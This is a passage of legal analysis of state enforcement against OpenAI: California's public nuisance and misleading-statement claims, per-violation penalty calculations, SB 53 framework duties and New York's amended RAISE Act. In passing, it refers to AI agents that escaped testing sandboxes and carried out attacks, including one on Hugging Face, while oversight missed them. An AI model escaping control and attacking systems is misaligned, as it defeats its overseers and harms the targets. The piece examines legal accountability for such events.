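For his public nuisance claim, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable, but not that it risked mass casualties. In *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court described the main test as whether the gravity of the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state argues the harm from unsafe testing outweighs its usefulness. OpenAI can rightly answer that testing dangerous abilities before release protects the public, but the same test in a better sandbox would have provided nearly all the benefit with less danger.

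A state can also allege negligence directly. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, Florida's complaint over ChatGPT includes two counts of negligence and two of product liability.

A claim that OpenAI misled the public avoids most of these questions. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight while missing signs that agents had escaped. He would have to identify a specific statement, show from logs or testimony what the company did, and persuade the judge that the statement was likely to mislead people. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he would not have to prove that anyone relied on it. OpenAI would probably answer that general assurances about safety are not factual promises. That defense might work for a statement that the company "takes safety seriously", but not for a statement that humans watch every test.

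The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and Bonta is suing two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the maximum would be $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted the same way, the maximum would be $88 million. For misleading statements, a judge might count each communication as a violation. That method led to a penalty of about $302 million in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of surgical mesh.

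Neither of the claims Bonta has brought is a direct action under SB 53, but the law could support one. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, which the law's author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake. That fairly describes the law's incident and safeguard provisions, but large developers must also follow their published frameworks, including what they say about risks from using models internally. If OpenAI's framework promised monitoring that the company did not carry out in July, Bonta could seek up to $1 million for the violation. He could also challenge a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless OpenAI had made it reasonably and in good faith.

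James will be able to bring similar claims under the amended RAISE Act from January 2027. National Law Review advises developers to assign someone to each commitment in their frameworks and keep evidence of how their assessments affected decisions. The same evidence would help her prove a breach.

The amended act does not provide for injunctions, but section 63(12) of the Executive Law does when a business repeatedly breaks the law. James could argue that a developer that repeatedly departs from its framework meets that condition, and ask a judge to order it to comply. The developer would reply that legislators chose penalties as the only remedy, although they also preserved other laws. Even if James won, the order would be only as strict as the framework, and the developer could publish a weaker framework.
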